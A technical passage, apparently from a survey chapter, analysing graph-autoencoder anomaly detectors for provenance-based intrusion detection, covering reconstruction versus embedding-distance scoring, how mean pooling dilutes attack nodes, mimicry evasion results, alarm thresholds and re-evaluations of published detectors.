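The tiny autoencoder from the previous section shows how each score can miss anomalies that the other catches. It compresses a pair (x, y) to the average z = (x + y)/2 and rebuilds it as (z, z). Its benign inputs run from (0, 0) to (10, 10), so their embeddings run from 0 to 10.

| Input | Embedding | Reconstruction error | Distance from benign embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
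| (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1000, 1000) | 1000 | 0 | 990 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The embedding distance catches the ransomware-like input (1000, 1000), which the reconstruction error misses. But the encoder gives (1, −1) the same embedding as the benign point (0, 0), so no distance between embeddings can separate them. The decoder is still useful here, because comparing its output with the input reveals what the encoder discarded. An engineer who keeps the decoder can compute both scores from one trained network.

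Jia and colleagues give two practical reasons for not scoring anomalies by reconstruction error in MAGIC. The model's edge loss covers only a sample of node pairs, so a single entity's error varies a lot with the sample. Also, a batch embedding is an average, with no original to compare it with.

Scoring by distance is slower at detection time. On E3-Trace, computing the embeddings took 5 seconds with a graphics card, while the neighbour search for about 684,000 entities took 825 seconds. Jia and colleagues state that search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored embeddings. Their claim is probably optimistic, because k-d trees lose much of their advantage when vectors have dozens of dimensions. For very large datasets, Jia and colleagues suggest cluster-based methods or approximate search.

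Distance also gives the analyst less detail than a high reconstruction error, which can point to one unexpected edge or feature. A large distance only marks the entity as unusual, though looking up its nearest benign neighbours may help a little.

Kim and colleagues provide the best direct comparison. They scored two kinds of graph autoencoder, GAE and GraphMAE, in two ways. GAE rebuilds edges, and GraphMAE rebuilds node features. The one-stage method uses the training loss as the anomaly score. The two-stage method averages each graph's node embeddings and passes the result to a separate anomaly detector. The table gives the AUROC on three of the ten datasets, in both directions, and the average over all twenty cases.

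| Dataset | GAE, loss | GAE, embedding | GraphMAE, loss | GraphMAE, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.767 | 0.529 | 0.625 | 0.524 |
| Protein, classes swapped | 0.458 | 0.717 | 0.585 | 0.700 |
| DD | 0.678 | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.615 |
| DD, classes swapped | 0.616 | 0.760 | 0.630 | 0.744 |
| AIDS | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.985 |
| AIDS, classes swapped | 0.722 | 0.890 | 0.933 | 0.830 |
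| Average of all twenty cases | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Embedding distance does better than reconstruction loss on average, but not reliably. For GAE, it did better in only 11 of the 20 cases. On the protein data, GAE's embedding score was useful in the direction where its loss was worse than chance, but almost useless in the other direction, where the loss worked well. Without labelled anomalies, an engineer could not have known which score to trust. The embedding scores did avoid the worst failures. None of the 40 fell below 0.5, while the loss scores went as low as 0.390.

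The separate detector was an ordinary autoencoder trained on the averaged embeddings, so its score is also a reconstruction error, this time for those embeddings, and the experiment doesn't test MAGIC's formula. Kim and colleagues also tuned each version separately, using some labelled anomalies, so the versions compared in the paired columns share a design but may have different trained weights.

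Much of the improvement over the plain reconstruction loss may come from the second-stage detector, which can also flag unusually low values, rather than from the embeddings. MUSE feeds the same kind of detector reconstruction errors instead of embeddings, and it beat every embedding-based version on eight of the ten datasets.

### Why reconstruction training doesn't fix distances

Training optimizes the encoder to produce embeddings from which the decoder can reconstruct the input. Many arrangements of the embeddings allow equally good reconstruction, but distances from benign embeddings can rank anomalies differently in each.

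This follows from the form of MAGIC's decoders, each of which starts by multiplying the embeddings by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix M,

(W · M⁻¹) · (M · z) = W · z

If the encoder outputs M · z instead of z, and the decoder uses W · M⁻¹ instead of W, the predictions and the reconstruction loss stay the same, but the distances between embeddings generally change.

If M doubles the first coordinate in the example of browsers and backup programs from the start of this section, the decoder compensates by halving its weights for that coordinate.

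| New embedding | Score before | Embedding after doubling | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 1.58 | (10, 1) | 2.03 |
| (1, 6) | 2.06 | (2, 6) | 1.49 |

With a threshold of 1.8, the detector flags only the second process before the change and only the first afterwards. Normalising by d̄ doesn't prevent this, because it corrects for stretching all coordinates equally but not for stretching one alone. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that MAGIC also uses, makes training prefer some arrangements over others, but that preference is based on the size of the weights and is unrelated to which behaviour is abnormal.

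Kipf and Welling's inner-product decoder has no weights that could compensate for changes in the embeddings, so the embeddings have less freedom to vary. Rotating or reflecting all of them preserves every inner product, but also every distance. However, the loss covers only benign nodes, so it doesn't determine where the encoder will put a node unlike any of them. That node could land in the middle of a benign cluster.

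OCGTL and GLAM, two of the detectors in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, train for distance directly by learning to pack the embeddings of normal graphs into a small sphere. This training doesn't ensure that anomalies fall outside the sphere. Averaged over the same twenty cases, the two detectors reached 0.70 and 0.66, no better than the embeddings of the two autoencoders.

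## Why one averaged embedding for a whole graph can be fooled

A detector that scores whole graphs by distance needs to represent every graph as a single vector of the same length. But the encoder outputs a vector for each node, so its output grows with the graph. With 16 numbers per node, a graph of 500 nodes produces 8,000 numbers and a graph of 2,000 nodes produces 32,000.

Pooling solves this problem by turning any number of node embeddings into one graph embedding. As *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) explains, the result must not depend on the order of the nodes. The simplest rule is the average:

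z̄ = (1/n) · Σ zᵢ, summed over all n nodes

An average doesn't grow with the graph, so the graphs of a long working day and a short one can have similar embeddings. Averaging also does well in ordinary tests. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, reports that elaborate pooling methods rarely improve much on a plain sum or mean for graph classification. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning on Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that, in its tests, a detector for anomalous nodes worked about equally well with the mean, the maximum and the minimum. Neither result involves an adversary, so an engineer can't rely on standard benchmarks to expose the weaknesses of averaging.

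### What averaging discards

A graph whose two nodes have the values −1 and +1 has a mean of 0, and so does a graph whose two nodes both have the value 0. If 0 is the normal value, the mean doesn't reveal that both nodes in the first graph are unusual. The sum is also 0 for both graphs, but the maximum is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

This loss of information depends on how the encoder represents the nodes. If every node also carried the square of its value, the first graph would average to (0, 1) and the second to (0, 0). Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out what each pooling rule can distinguish with the best possible encoding. They assumed that node features come from a countable set, such as a list of node types.

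- The sum can distinguish any two collections of nodes, up to a fixed maximum size.
- The mean can distinguish only different proportions.
- The maximum can distinguish only which kinds of node occur, not how many there are.

The next table shows this for graphs in which a process has the embedding (1, 0) and a file has (0, 1).

| Graph | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 process, 1 file | (0.50, 0.50) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
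| 2 processes, 2 files | (0.50, 0.50) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 2 processes, 1 file | (0.67, 0.33) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

The first two graphs have the same mean under any encoding, because doubling the number of nodes of every kind leaves the average unchanged. Ten identical break-ins on a day with ten times the usual activity would have the same average as one break-in on an ordinary day.

Xu and colleagues compared averaging with summing inside the message-passing layers, using graphs of Reddit discussions in which every node had the same features. Neural networks that averaged over a node's neighbours classified 50.0% of the graphs correctly, which is chance level for two classes, while those that summed over the neighbours reached 92.4%. Both kinds averaged the node embeddings in the final pooling step, because this gave better test results on the social network datasets. An average over the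 whole graph can therefore work well if the node embeddings already describe the graph's structure.

Even a sum has a limit when node embeddings contain continuous numbers, as most do, rather than types from a list. According to *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a sum-based method needs a vector of at least M numbers to represent every continuous function of M numbers. A 16-number embedding is far below that minimum for a graph with 2,000 nodes.

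These results concern whether two graphs get different embeddings. A distance-based detector depends on how far apart the embeddings lie, which Xu and colleagues left open.

### The detection limit

Let c be the centre of the benign graph embeddings. Suppose that a share p of a graph's nodes lies at distance d from c, all in the same direction u (a vector of length 1), and that the remaining nodes average to c. Then

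z̄ = p · (c + d · u) + (1 − p) · c = c + p · d · u

so the graph embedding lies at distance p · d from the centre. With a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm only if

p · d > τ, or equivalently p > τ / d

With d = 10 and τ = 1, more than 10% of the nodes must be anomalous. The table shows 100 anomalous nodes in graphs of different sizes.

| Nodes in the graph | Anomalous share | Distance of the graph | Alarm | Anomalous nodes needed |
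|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 2.0 | Yes | More than 50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.0 | No | More than 100 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.5 | No | More than 200 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 | No | More than 1,000 |

Each anomalous node is at distance 10 in every row, so a detector that scored nodes separately would give them the same scores in all four graphs. Averaging hides them because the rest of the graph has grown, and a graph can grow without an adversary, for example on a busy afternoon.

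The phishing attack in MAGIC's E3-Trace test involved five entities alongside 616,025 benign ones. If they all belonged to one graph, the attack's five embeddings would have to lie more than 120,000 times the threshold distance from the centre for the average to cross the threshold.

The first of the formula's several assumptions favours the detector, because anomalous nodes can cancel each other out in the average. If half of them lie at +10 and half at −10, the graph's distance is 0, however large their share. As long as the ordinary nodes average to c, the graph's distance is at most p times the average distance of the anomalous nodes.

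In practice, the ordinary nodes will average to a point near c. Suppose that point is 0.6 from c, and 15% of the nodes are anomalous at distance 10. The graph's averaged embedding is then 2.01 from c if the two deviations point the same way and 0.99 if they point in opposite directions. With a threshold of 1, the same anomalies trigger an alarm in the first case but not in the second.

The formula also assumes that d and p are fixed, but message passing can change both. It can lower d by mixing an anomalous node with ordinary neighbours, and raise p by making those neighbours look unusual. Which effect is larger depends on the graph and the trained weights.

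Many detectors measure the distance to the nearest benign training graph instead of a centre. The limit still holds, because if one of the training graphs lies at c, the nearest one can't be further away than p · d.

#### Why a tighter threshold only moves the limit

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.25 reduces the share of anomalous nodes needed for detection from 10% to 2.5%. The detector would then find 100 anomalous nodes in a graph of 2,000, but not in one of 5,000. It would also raise more false alarms, because some benign graphs lie more than 0.25 from the centre.

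Large graphs do have steadier averages, so an engineer could use a lower threshold for them. If the values of benign nodes vary independently with standard deviation s, the average of n nodes has a standard deviation of s/√n. In one dimension, with the threshold at three standard deviations, an alarm requires more than

3 · s · √n / d

anomalous nodes. With s = 5 and d = 10, this is about 34 nodes in a graph of 500, 67 in a graph of 2,000 and 335 in a graph of 50,000. The necessary share falls as the graph grows, but the necessary number still rises, so an attack of fixed size eventually drops below the limit.

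Real thresholds would have to be higher than this, because benign nodes don't vary independently. A software update can change thousands of them at once, and averaging more nodes from the same day doesn't remove that variation.

### A full graph autoencoder against modified attacks

Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, tested five provenance-based detectors against mimicry. One of them was a "full graph autoencoder" that they built themselves. It works as follows:

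1. A graph convolutional encoder computes an embedding for every node.
2. During training, an inner-product decoder reconstructs the edges, as in Kipf and Welling's model.
3. The detector averages the node embeddings into one graph embedding.
4. The anomaly score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest training graph.
5. The threshold is the tightest one that still classifies every benign validation graph as benign.

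The test used the StreamSpot dataset, which contains 100 graphs for each of five benign activities and one attack through the Firefox browser. Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors only on graphs of someone browsing the CNN website. They chose a single activity to help the detectors, because it allows tighter bounds around normal behaviour.

The autoencoder perfectly separated the original attack graphs from the benign ones. But it missed all 100 modified versions, which contained the same attack.

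Both results fit the detection limit. Goyal and colleagues note that the original attack graphs contain only attack behaviour. The anomalous share p is therefore close to 1, and averaging does very little to hinder detection. The perfect score on these graphs is much less impressive as a result, because on a real computer an attack runs alongside ordinary work. In the modified graphs, the malicious nodes were still present but no longer determined the average. A loose threshold can't explain the failure, since any tighter threshold would have flagged at least one benign validation graph.

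The same weakness affects detectors that aren't autoencoders. Unicorn, another of the five, represents a graph by the normalised frequencies of its small substructures. Goyal and colleagues point out that normalisation reduces the contribution of malicious substructures as the rest of the graph grows. Unicorn and the other three detectors also missed every modified attack.

The autoencoder result has limits. Goyal and colleagues built the detector because SIGL is closed-source, but SIGL itself scores small installation graphs by their largest errors, so its performance against these attacks remains unknown. They also tested the full graph autoencoder on only one dataset with one attack scenario, and 100 recordings of the same attack are much weaker evidence than 100 different attacks would be.

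The test also scored graphs by the distance between embeddings, not by reconstruction error. The decoder might have reconstructed the modified graphs badly, but the detector didn't use its output after training. Because the pooling rule never changed, the test can't separate the effect of averaging from any weakness in the encoder. Goyal and colleagues studied attackers with less knowledge of the target, but only against StreamSpot's own detector, Unicorn and ProvDetector.

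### Sum, maximum and attention

The obvious remedy is to replace the average with another pooling rule. In the next example, ordinary nodes have the value 3 and 100 anomalous nodes have the value 13, so d is again 10. The table gives the distance between the graph's pooled value and that of a benign graph of the same size.

| Pooling rule | 500 nodes | 2,000 nodes | 100,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
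| Mean | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attention, with 20 times the weight on anomalous nodes | 8.3 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom 10% | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

#### Sum

The sum keeps the full effect of the anomalies, but it also changes with the size of the graph. The 500-node attack graph has a sum of 2,500, almost the same as the 2,499 of a benign graph with 833 nodes. In the largest graph, the 100 anomalous nodes add 1,000 to a benign sum of 300,000, about as much as 333 extra ordinary nodes would. Benign activity can easily vary by more than 0.3% from day to day, so a threshold loose enough to tolerate that variation would miss the attack.

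Removing the effect of size from a summed embedding can bring back the original problem, since dividing the sum by the number of nodes gives the mean. StreamSpot's detector adds up vectors for all the substructures in a graph and then keeps only the sign of each number in the total. A small malicious contribution usually can't change that sign when a large benign contribution has the opposite sign.

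#### Maximum

Maximum pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate, so extra ordinary nodes don't dilute an anomaly. *Deep Graph-level Anomaly Detection by Glocal Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Pang and colleagues, 2021) uses it in its detector because anomaly detection depends on extreme features.

But an anomalous node with the value −7 is also at distance 10 from the ordinary value, and it leaves the maximum at 3. In several dimensions, different nodes can supply the largest values and hide a third node. Suppose a graph contains browsers at (10, 0) and backup programs at (0, 10). Its maximum is (10, 10), and adding an anomalous node at (8, 8) doesn't change it. A larger benign graph is also likely to contain more extreme values, which widens the range of values an anomalous node can have without changing the maximum.

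The maximum can cause false alarms as well. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) compares the two rules on collections of items, where each collection has one label. When only a few items are positive, the negative majority outweighs them in the mean, while under the maximum a single high-scoring negative item can cause a false positive. In a provenance graph, that item could be one new but harmless program.

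Scoring only the most unusual parts of a graph doesn't guarantee detection either. ProvDetector scores only the 20 least regular paths in each graph, and it also missed all the modified attacks in Goyal and colleagues' tests.

#### Attention

Attention pooling takes an average using learned weights like those in MAGIC's encoder. In the example above, each anomalous node gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. This helps a lot in the two smaller graphs, but in the graph of 100,000 nodes the distance is only 0.2.

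The reason is that the weights usually come from the softmax function, which turns each node's relevance score into a positive weight and makes all the weights add up to 1. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a limit on these weights. If the relevance scores differ by at most δ, and the softmax has its standard temperature of 1, then

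weight of any node ≤ e^δ / n

In Gemma 2B, a small language model, they measured an average δ of 5.69, which would allow a weight about 300 times the uniform 1/n. That multiple is large but fixed, so the weight still approaches zero as n grows. They also trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out on larger ones.

A detector trained only on benign data also has no obvious way to learn the right weights. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) learns them from labelled collections, but benign data contains no examples of the nodes that should get more weight. The network might even give unfamiliar nodes less weight than ordinary ones. If an anomalous node got one-twentieth of an ordinary node's weight, the distance in the 500-node example would fall from 8.3 to about 0.12.

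*Accurate Learning of Graph Representations with Graph Multiset Pooling* (2021) proves that a form of attention pooling can give different collections of nodes different embeddings. This answers the question that Xu and colleagues studied, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack graph's embedding will be far from a benign graph's.

### How much information pooling loses in practice

Ma and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this question, though their detector isn't an autoencoder. They train one graph network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights, and use the prediction error as the anomaly score because it should be higher for unfamiliar graphs. The full score adds the error for the pooled graph embedding to the average error for the node embeddings. They also tested each part alone on 16 datasets, and the AUROC results for five of them are below.

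| Dataset | Average nodes per graph | Pooled graph only | Nodes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 284 | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Reddit | 430 | 0.574 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| NCI1 | 30 | 0.458 | 0.682 | 0.683 |
| Enzymes | 33 | 0.642 | 0.505 | 0.636 |
| IMDB | 20 | 0.610 | 0.490 | 0.514 |

The node errors alone did better than the pooled embedding alone on 12 of the 16 datasets. On DD, the pooled embedding was barely better than chance, while the node errors worked well. This detector uses maximum pooling, so replacing the average with the maximum still loses some information needed to detect anomalies.

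The pooled embedding did better on Enzymes and IMDB. Ma and colleagues distinguish graphs that are anomalous because of individual nodes from graphs whose overall properties are unusual. A graph of ordinary nodes in a strange arrangement or mixture belongs to the second group, and scoring each node separately can miss it. A detector without the graph embedding may therefore miss some anomalies.

The node part of the score is also an average, but it measures each node's error before averaging. In the example with −1 and +1, the average lies at distance 0 from the normal value, while the average of the two distances is 1. Measuring first therefore keeps opposite deviations from cancelling out, but it does not prevent the dilution that also affects averaged reconstruction errors.

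Pooling can also describe the whole distribution of node values, for example with a histogram. *Studying The Effect of MIL Pooling Filters on MIL Tasks* (2020) found that distribution-based pooling performed better overall than the mean or the maximum. A histogram would easily distinguish {−1, +1} from {0, 0}, which have the same mean. But 100 anomalous nodes among 2,000 fill only 5% of a normalised histogram, so an ordinary distance between histograms may still be small.

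### Breakdown points and robust averages

Statisticians have long used medians and trimmed means because a few extreme values can't distort them much. They measure this resistance by the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of the inputs that someone must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, define it for n inputs as

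breakdown point = the smallest m/n for which changing m inputs can move the result without limit

An average's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of its values that must be changed to move it arbitrarily far. For the mean of n values, this is 1/n, because one sufficiently extreme value can move the mean anywhere, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the graph grows. The sum and the maximum have the same breakdown point. The median's is about 1/2, the highest possible for a sensible average.

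The trimmed mean falls between the mean and the median in robustness. It sorts the values, removes a share α from each end and averages the rest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, give its breakdown point as (⌊αn⌋ + 1)/n, where ⌊αn⌋ is αn rounded down. With 500 nodes and α = 0.1, an attacker would have to corrupt 51 nodes to move the result arbitrarily far.

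The mean has the lowest possible breakdown point because a single corrupted value, if large enough, can move it any distance. The 100 anomalous nodes among 2,000 in the example barely move it because they lie only 10 from the centre. One node at distance 5,000 would move the average by 2.5 and cause an alarm, but an encoder whose outputs stay within a limited range can't produce such a node.

For whole-graph anomaly detection, a high breakdown point is mostly a disadvantage. Robust rules discard or down-weight a minority that differs from the rest, and that minority may be the attack. In the table of pooling rules, the median doesn't change when 20% of the nodes are anomalous. The trimmed mean moves by 1.25 in the graph of 500 nodes because it removes only 50 of the 100 anomalous nodes, but it removes all the anomalous nodes in the graph of 2,000.

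Geisler and colleagues propose a smoother alternative called the Soft Medoid, a weighted average that gives most weight to the points closest to all the others. Its breakdown point is also about 1/2. A detector that pooled nodes this way would give the least weight to the most unusual ones, which is the opposite of what it needs.

Geisler and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, proposed their method for a different purpose. They wanted to protect message passing in networks that classify nodes, where an attacker adds a misleading edge but most of a node's other neighbours are genuine. Chen and colleagues showed that for 79.6% of nodes in the Cora citation network, adding one well-chosen edge could change the class predicted by ordinary graph convolution, while deleting one edge could do so for only 14.3%. Geisler and colleagues report that the Soft Medoid made a network about three times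 as robust on Cora ML, a related dataset, and eight times as robust for nodes with few edges.

A graph autoencoder could use robust aggregation in its encoder and keep a different rule for pooling. This might stop a few added edges from disguising a malicious node, but it could also remove useful evidence. If a browser has 30 ordinary neighbours and one edge to a password file, the password file would barely affect a median over the neighbours, and the browser's embedding would look almost normal.

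## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring detection

Without recorded attacks, engineers have to choose the alarm threshold from benign data alone. They usually keep some benign graphs out of training, score them, and set the threshold near the top of those scores.

### Thresholds from benign scores

Four rules are common:

- **Highest score.** The threshold is the largest score of any benign validation graph.
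- **Mean plus three standard deviations.** SIGL uses this one.
- **Percentile.** The threshold is the score that only a chosen share of the validation graphs exceed, such as 1%.
- **Fitted tail.** The engineer fits a curve to the scores above some high level u and extends it to rarer values.

The simplest curve for the last rule is an exponential:

P(score > t) = r · e^(−(t − u)/b)

Here r is the share of validation scores above u, and b is the average amount by which those scores exceed u. Setting the probability equal to a target false-alarm rate q gives the threshold τ = u + b · ln(r/q).

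Suppose 200 benign validation graphs have a mean score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The three highest scores are 1.14, 1.10 and 1.07, and ten scores exceed u = 1.00 by an average of 0.05. Suppose one ordinary graph is then replaced with one that was recorded during an operating system upgrade and scores 3.00.

| Rule | Threshold before | Threshold with the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.14 | 3.00 |
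| Mean plus three standard deviations | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| 99th percentile (two graphs above) | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Exponential tail, q = 0.1% | 1.20 | 1.91 |

Before the replacement, an attack that scores 1.60 raises an alarm under every rule. After it, the highest-score rule and the fitted tail both miss the attack. The fitted tail misses it because the single upgrade raises b from 0.05 to 0.23, which pushes the threshold above 1.60.

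The engineer could delete the upgrade graph as an outlier, but then the next upgrade would raise an alarm. A percentile threshold has a similar drawback, since by design about 1% of benign graphs will raise alarms.

The highest-score rule is still popular. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes it as the threshold in Orthrus, their team's detector. The rule needs no tuning. If new benign scores come from the same source as the n validation scores, the chance that a new one exceeds them all is at most 1/(n + 1). With 200 validation graphs, this limit is about 0.5%.

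On real computers, new benign activity often doesn't resemble earlier activity. *How Far Should We Need to Go* measured the share of each process's log entries that were unfamiliar. In DARPA's E3 data, over 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar entries. On a real host, only about 65% did, and about 20% of processes had only unfamiliar entries. When benign activity changed often, three of the five detectors in the study had false-positive rates above 23% without any attack. A proposed remedy cut the rate from about 25% to about 10%, which would still mean about 100,000 false alarms per million benign nodes.

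Thresholds also transfer badly between machines. After training on a Linux sandbox, MAGIC ran on a Windows one with its default settings and flagged 93% of the malicious nodes and 99% of the benign ones.

### Rules that expect an attack

*OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) sets the threshold from an assumed share of anomalies. It encodes nodes with a graph network and scores them by their distance from the centre of the benign embeddings. It estimates the share of anomalies from labelled validation data, keeping it between 0.1% and 5%, and assumes 0.1% if there are no labels. On a clean computer with a million nodes that behave as they did in training, the 0.1% setting would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

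OCR-APT therefore filters the flagged nodes. It joins them into connected groups, adds up the scores in each group and drops groups with a total below 10. On a simulated Windows server, the filter raised precision from 0.32 to 0.74, while recall fell from 1.00 to 0.93. The groups have to stay small, because false positives on THEIA rose from 0 to about 21,500 when Aly and colleagues let groups extend two hops from a starting node instead of one.

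Orthrus splits the nodes above its threshold into two clusters by score and reports only the higher-scoring cluster. Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026), in *PIDSMAKER*, warn that such clustering steps can assume an attack is present, which brings knowledge of the test data into the detector. If a few harmless nodes cross the threshold on a day without an attack, the clustering still puts some of them in the higher-scoring cluster. PIDSMAKER, the team's software for comparing detectors, keeps this step in its standard configuration of Orthrus.

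### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a graph has a million benign nodes and 50 malicious ones. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90% raises 1,000 false alarms and 45 true ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need 87 hours to check them all. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0045% for half of the alarms to be real.

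Let TP be the number of malicious nodes flagged, FN the number missed, FP the number of benign nodes flagged and TN the number correctly ignored. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0 for random guessing. In the example, accuracy is 99.9%, but precision is 0.043 and MCC is 0.20. When nearly all nodes are benign and the false-positive rate is low, MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall, so a large number of false alarms lowers it even if the detector finds every attack.

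AUROC can stay high in the same situation. Suppose detector A ranks all 50 malicious nodes just below the 1,000 highest-scoring benign ones. Each malicious node still outranks 99.9% of the benign nodes, so the AUROC is 0.999. Detector B ranks 45 malicious nodes at the top and the other five in the middle of the benign nodes, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. An analyst who checks the first 100 alarms finds 45 malicious nodes with B and none with A. AUROC weights all benign nodes equally, so the 1,000 that outrank the malicious nodes under A lower its score by only 0.001.

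The next table shows this for real detectors, using results from the industrial study's Windows sandbox, which has 44 malicious and about 23,600 benign nodes. The precision and MCC values are calculated from the study's average counts over ten runs.

| Detector | AUROC | Malicious nodes found | False alarms | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.74 | 32 | 10,632 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
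| FLASH | 0.90 | 11 | 1,123 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| KAIROS | 0.94 | 42 | 2,821 | 0.015 | 0.11 |
| Orthrus | 0.97 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Orthrus had the best AUROC, 0.968, but detected only one of the 44 malicious nodes. With a lower threshold, it would have detected more but also raised more false alarms. At that AUROC, a malicious node had on average about 760 benign nodes ranked above it.

The test was hard for all of these detectors because their training data covered only system initialization, and much of the later benign activity was new to them. The five detectors in the study had an average AUROC of 0.87 in this sandbox, but only 0.61 against a real-world attack that mined cryptocurrency and 0.57 against another that stole information.

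Recall can also be low because the threshold is badly set, even when the detector ranks nodes well. When FLASH was trained on Windows and tested on Linux, it had an AUROC of 0.93 but found only 2 of 842 malicious nodes. Almost half of the nodes in that test were malicious, so a lower threshold could probably have found most of them without raising too many false alarms.

### Which flagged nodes count as false alarms

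Precision also depends on how the evaluator counts true and false positives. Aly and colleagues use the same two-hop rule as the tests of MAGIC and KAIROS. They don't count a flagged benign node as a false positive if it is within two hops of an anomalous one, and they count a malicious node as detected if the detector flags any node within two hops of it.

This scoring is generous. For example, if an antivirus service scans 5,000 files and one is malicious, the service is one hop from the malicious file and every other file is two hops away. A detector that flags all 4,999 harmless files then has no false positives, and one that flags only the antivirus service gets perfect precision and recall.

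Aly and colleagues deserve credit for also measuring what happens without the rule. They ran FLASH, which flags nodes whose type it predicts wrongly, and their own detector under both ways of counting:

| Dataset | FLASH precision, two-hop rule | FLASH, direct hits only | OCR-APT precision, two-hop rule | OCR-APT, direct hits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 0.93 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRACE | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
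| THEIA | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Recall hardly changed. On CADETS, which has 12,810 nodes labeled malicious, FLASH's lower precision means about 6,900 false alarms instead of 960.

The stricter count may still be lenient, because those labels are broad. Bilot and Pasquier report that their team compared DARPA's written attack descriptions with the logs by hand and found 41 to 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier papers had labelled thousands. If CADETS has at most 123 malicious nodes, a detector that flagged exactly the 12,810 nodes labelled malicious would have a precision of 1.00 under the old labels and less than 0.01 under the new ones.

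Bilot and Pasquier describe two other ways evaluations inflate results. Some score whole batches of events, so benign events recorded alongside an attack count as malicious. Others label everything that descends from a compromised process as malicious, including the normal work the process does after the break-in.

### Re-running published detectors

OCR-APT's main comparison reports near-perfect accuracy for most detectors on the DARPA data, but Aly and colleagues took most of the rival results from the original papers. Where they did run earlier systems themselves, the results varied:

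- FLASH closely matched its published results.
- ThreaTrace reached an average F1 of 0.595 on the E3 data with a standard deviation of 0.434. Its developers confirmed the instability, and Aly and colleagues used the published figures instead.
- NodLink, run with its own scripts on its own simulated dataset, had precision of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.14 on three hosts.

In their fairest comparison, Aly and colleagues replaced only OCR-APT's graph model. Kipf and Welling's graph autoencoder matched the original model on an Ubuntu server, with an F1 of 0.97 for both. It did worse on a Windows desktop (0.83 against 0.97) and much worse on a Windows server (0.40 against 0.82), where it found 93% of the malicious nodes but only about a quarter of its alarms were correct. Two other autoencoder-based models, CONAD and AnomalyDAE, found nothing on that server. Aly and colleagues tuned their own model's settings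 for F1, which may have widened the gaps.

*Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest re-evaluation. It tested eight detectors in one framework and concluded that none is ready for practical use, despite near-perfect published results. The eight are KAIROS, MAGIC, SIGL, FLASH, ThreaTrace, NodLink, R-CAID and Orthrus (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*). The test data came from nine DARPA datasets, three each from E3, E5 and OpTC, and the experiments took 453 days of computing time.

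The team's main measure was attack detection precision (ADP), the area under the curve that plots the share of attacks detected against precision. An attack counts as detected once the detector flags one of its nodes. If a dataset has three attacks, the detector might rank one node from each of two attacks first, then 97 benign nodes, then a node from the third attack. It detects two-thirds of the attacks at perfect precision, but detecting all three lowers precision to 0.03, so the ADP is about 0.68. Unlike node-level recall, ADP gives a five-node phishing attack the same weight as a port scan with 67,000 nodes.

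Bilot and colleagues trained each configuration from scratch five times, and the results differed significantly between runs for every system they tested. They measured this variation as a relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. By that formula, ThreaTrace's F1 varied by 73% in the tests by Aly and colleagues. A single published run can therefore be a poor predictor of the next run's results. In *PIDSMAKER*, Bilot and colleagues suggest that the results probably vary because training rewards a network for predicting properties of the graph, not for finding attacks, so only some runs happen to learn useful features.

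The simple alternative, Velox, has no graph network. It uses word2vec to turn the file paths, command lines and network addresses at both ends of an event into vectors, and a small neural network predicts the event's type from them. The prediction error is the anomaly score. Bilot and colleagues report that this model reached state-of-the-art detection on five of seven DARPA datasets (probably counting the three OpTC hosts as one). On E3-CADETS, only Velox and Orthrus found all three attacks with high precision, and Velox needed much less time and memory.

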